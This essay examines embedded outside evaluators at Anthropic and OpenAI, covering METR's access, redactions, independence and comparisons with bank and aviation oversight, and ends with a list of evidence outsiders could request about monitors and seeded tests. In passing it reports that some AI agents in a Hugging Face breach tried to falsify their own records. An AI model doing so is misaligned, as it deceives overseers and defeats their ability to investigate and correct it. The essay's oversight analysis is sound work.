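In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He wrote that they would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

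| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, with other organisations on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | For METR, close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Whatever falls within each organisation's agreed scope |
| Publication | METR publishes its own findings and Anthropic can't veto them | Each organisation publishes independently |
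| What the company can withhold | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay |

The METR team at Anthropic also has company hardware and desks, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

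Broad access suits someone looking for failures that nobody has thought of. An evaluator with an agreed scope can go deeper into one subject but may not be able to follow a lead outside it. OpenAI, however, has four organisations with different methods, so they are less likely to all share a blind spot. If their scopes don't overlap, nobody can compare their lists of failures to estimate what they all missed. METR also works inside both companies, so a weakness in its approach could affect both sets of findings.

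The ban on vetoes is an improvement. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review of the risk report and to redact any part of it. It used neither right, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback. But when a company can suppress bad reviews, a favourable one is weaker evidence, because an unfavourable one might not have been published.

A company that can't veto a report may still remove much of what readers need to check it. Also in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This project was separate from the embedded team's work, where Anthropic has narrower redaction rights, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will use those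 rights.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown competitors how to go faster and made the risks worse, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable for research methods, but it would be a much weaker reason to withhold a monitor's miss rate or the date staff noticed an incident, since neither helps anyone build a better model.

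METR limited the damage by saying which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't. Readers still had to trust its judgement of the hidden evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reported some disagreement within METR's team.

### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies do give it access to their models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

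Gyges argues that METR is still too close to Anthropic. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges thinks that if the METR staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet that standard, METR itself would probably have to withdraw. METR also needs companies to keep inviting it. It acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four developers, that its need for good relations with them had shaped its process.

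These ties are a good reason to discount METR's favourable findings somewhat, but a weaker reason to dismiss METR altogether, because it has repeatedly published findings unwelcome to Anthropic. Someone who suspects METR of being too friendly to Anthropic should take its criticism of the August report more seriously.

Gyges's objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and METR can't order it to fix a monitor or stop a training run. METR can only publish, which puts pressure on Anthropic only if customers, investors or governments react. Others who could demand scrutiny may not do so. Zvi noted that Anthropic's trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

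### Bank examiners and aviation investigators

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some large banks. Both see a company's ordinary work as it happens, so the company can't prepare a special version of it for an inspection.

The comparison with bank examiners fails on legal power. A bank can't send its examiners home, and their regulator can order it to change, whereas METR is there by invitation. The comparison also fails on scale. Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and procedures that examiners have studied for decades. Rotation matters because people who share an office for years may become reluctant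 to criticise each other.

Krell also warns that people given employee-level access will have as much to read as employees do. Six people couldn't have read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's wide search for break-ins flagged. Random samples and seeded tests can measure a process of any size, so they don't have to read everything, but they must be allowed to choose the samples and plant the tests themselves.

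Bank examiners use agreed measures, such as how much capital a bank holds against its losses. By contrast, Manheim and Homewood describe measures of meaningful oversight as even more rudimentary than those for AI models. But embedded evaluators are more open about their findings. METR publishes its findings, while bank examiners usually keep theirs about a particular bank confidential.

Aviation investigators are a better model for what should happen after an accident. In many countries they work for a public body separate from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator. They have a legal right to the evidence, and they publish what they find so that others can prevent similar crashes. No AI evaluator has comparable legal powers, and METR could investigate the Hugging Face breach only within limits that OpenAI set.

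The evidence is different too, because some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to falsify their own records, while an aircraft's crew can't rewrite the flight recorder. Airlines also fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one crash can protect thousands of flights, but an AI developer may have replaced the model before the investigation ends. Investigators of AI failures therefore have to concentrate on what lasts longer than a model, such as who receives alerts, who can stop a test and how teams share warnings.

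### What an outsider should ask for

A regulator, a large customer or a journalist could reasonably ask a company for the following evidence:

1. A list of every place where its models run, including training, tests and internal use, with the share of activity that each monitor covers and a plain statement of what nobody watches.
2. The results of recent seeded tests by someone outside the monitoring team, including how many failures they planted, of what kinds, and how many the process caught.
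3. The number of flags each reviewer handles, and how often a second reader finds that a reviewer dismissed a correct one.
4. A timeline for each serious incident, showing when it happened, when staff noticed it, when someone decided what to do, when the behaviour had stopped everywhere and when victims received a warning.
5. Two independent searches of the same records, with the number of failures that each found and the number they shared.
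6. A list of repaired faults, how the company tested each repair, and whether anything similar has happened since.
7. The names of the roles that can stop a system without asking anyone, and the date when someone last did so, either in a drill or for real.
8. The evaluators' terms, including who pays them, what they couldn't see, what the company redacted and who can end their access.
9. The models and uses to which all of these results apply, and the changes that would require new tests.

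A company will have good reasons to keep some of this private. If it published its seeded tests, for example, people could learn what its monitors look for. It could instead show the details to an evaluator and publish only the totals. Companies can share sensitive evidence when they want to. For an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received text that Anthropic had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

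An outsider who can get only one item should probably ask for the results of the seeded tests. A company can't produce those results by writing a better policy, and each miss shows it a specific fault to fix.
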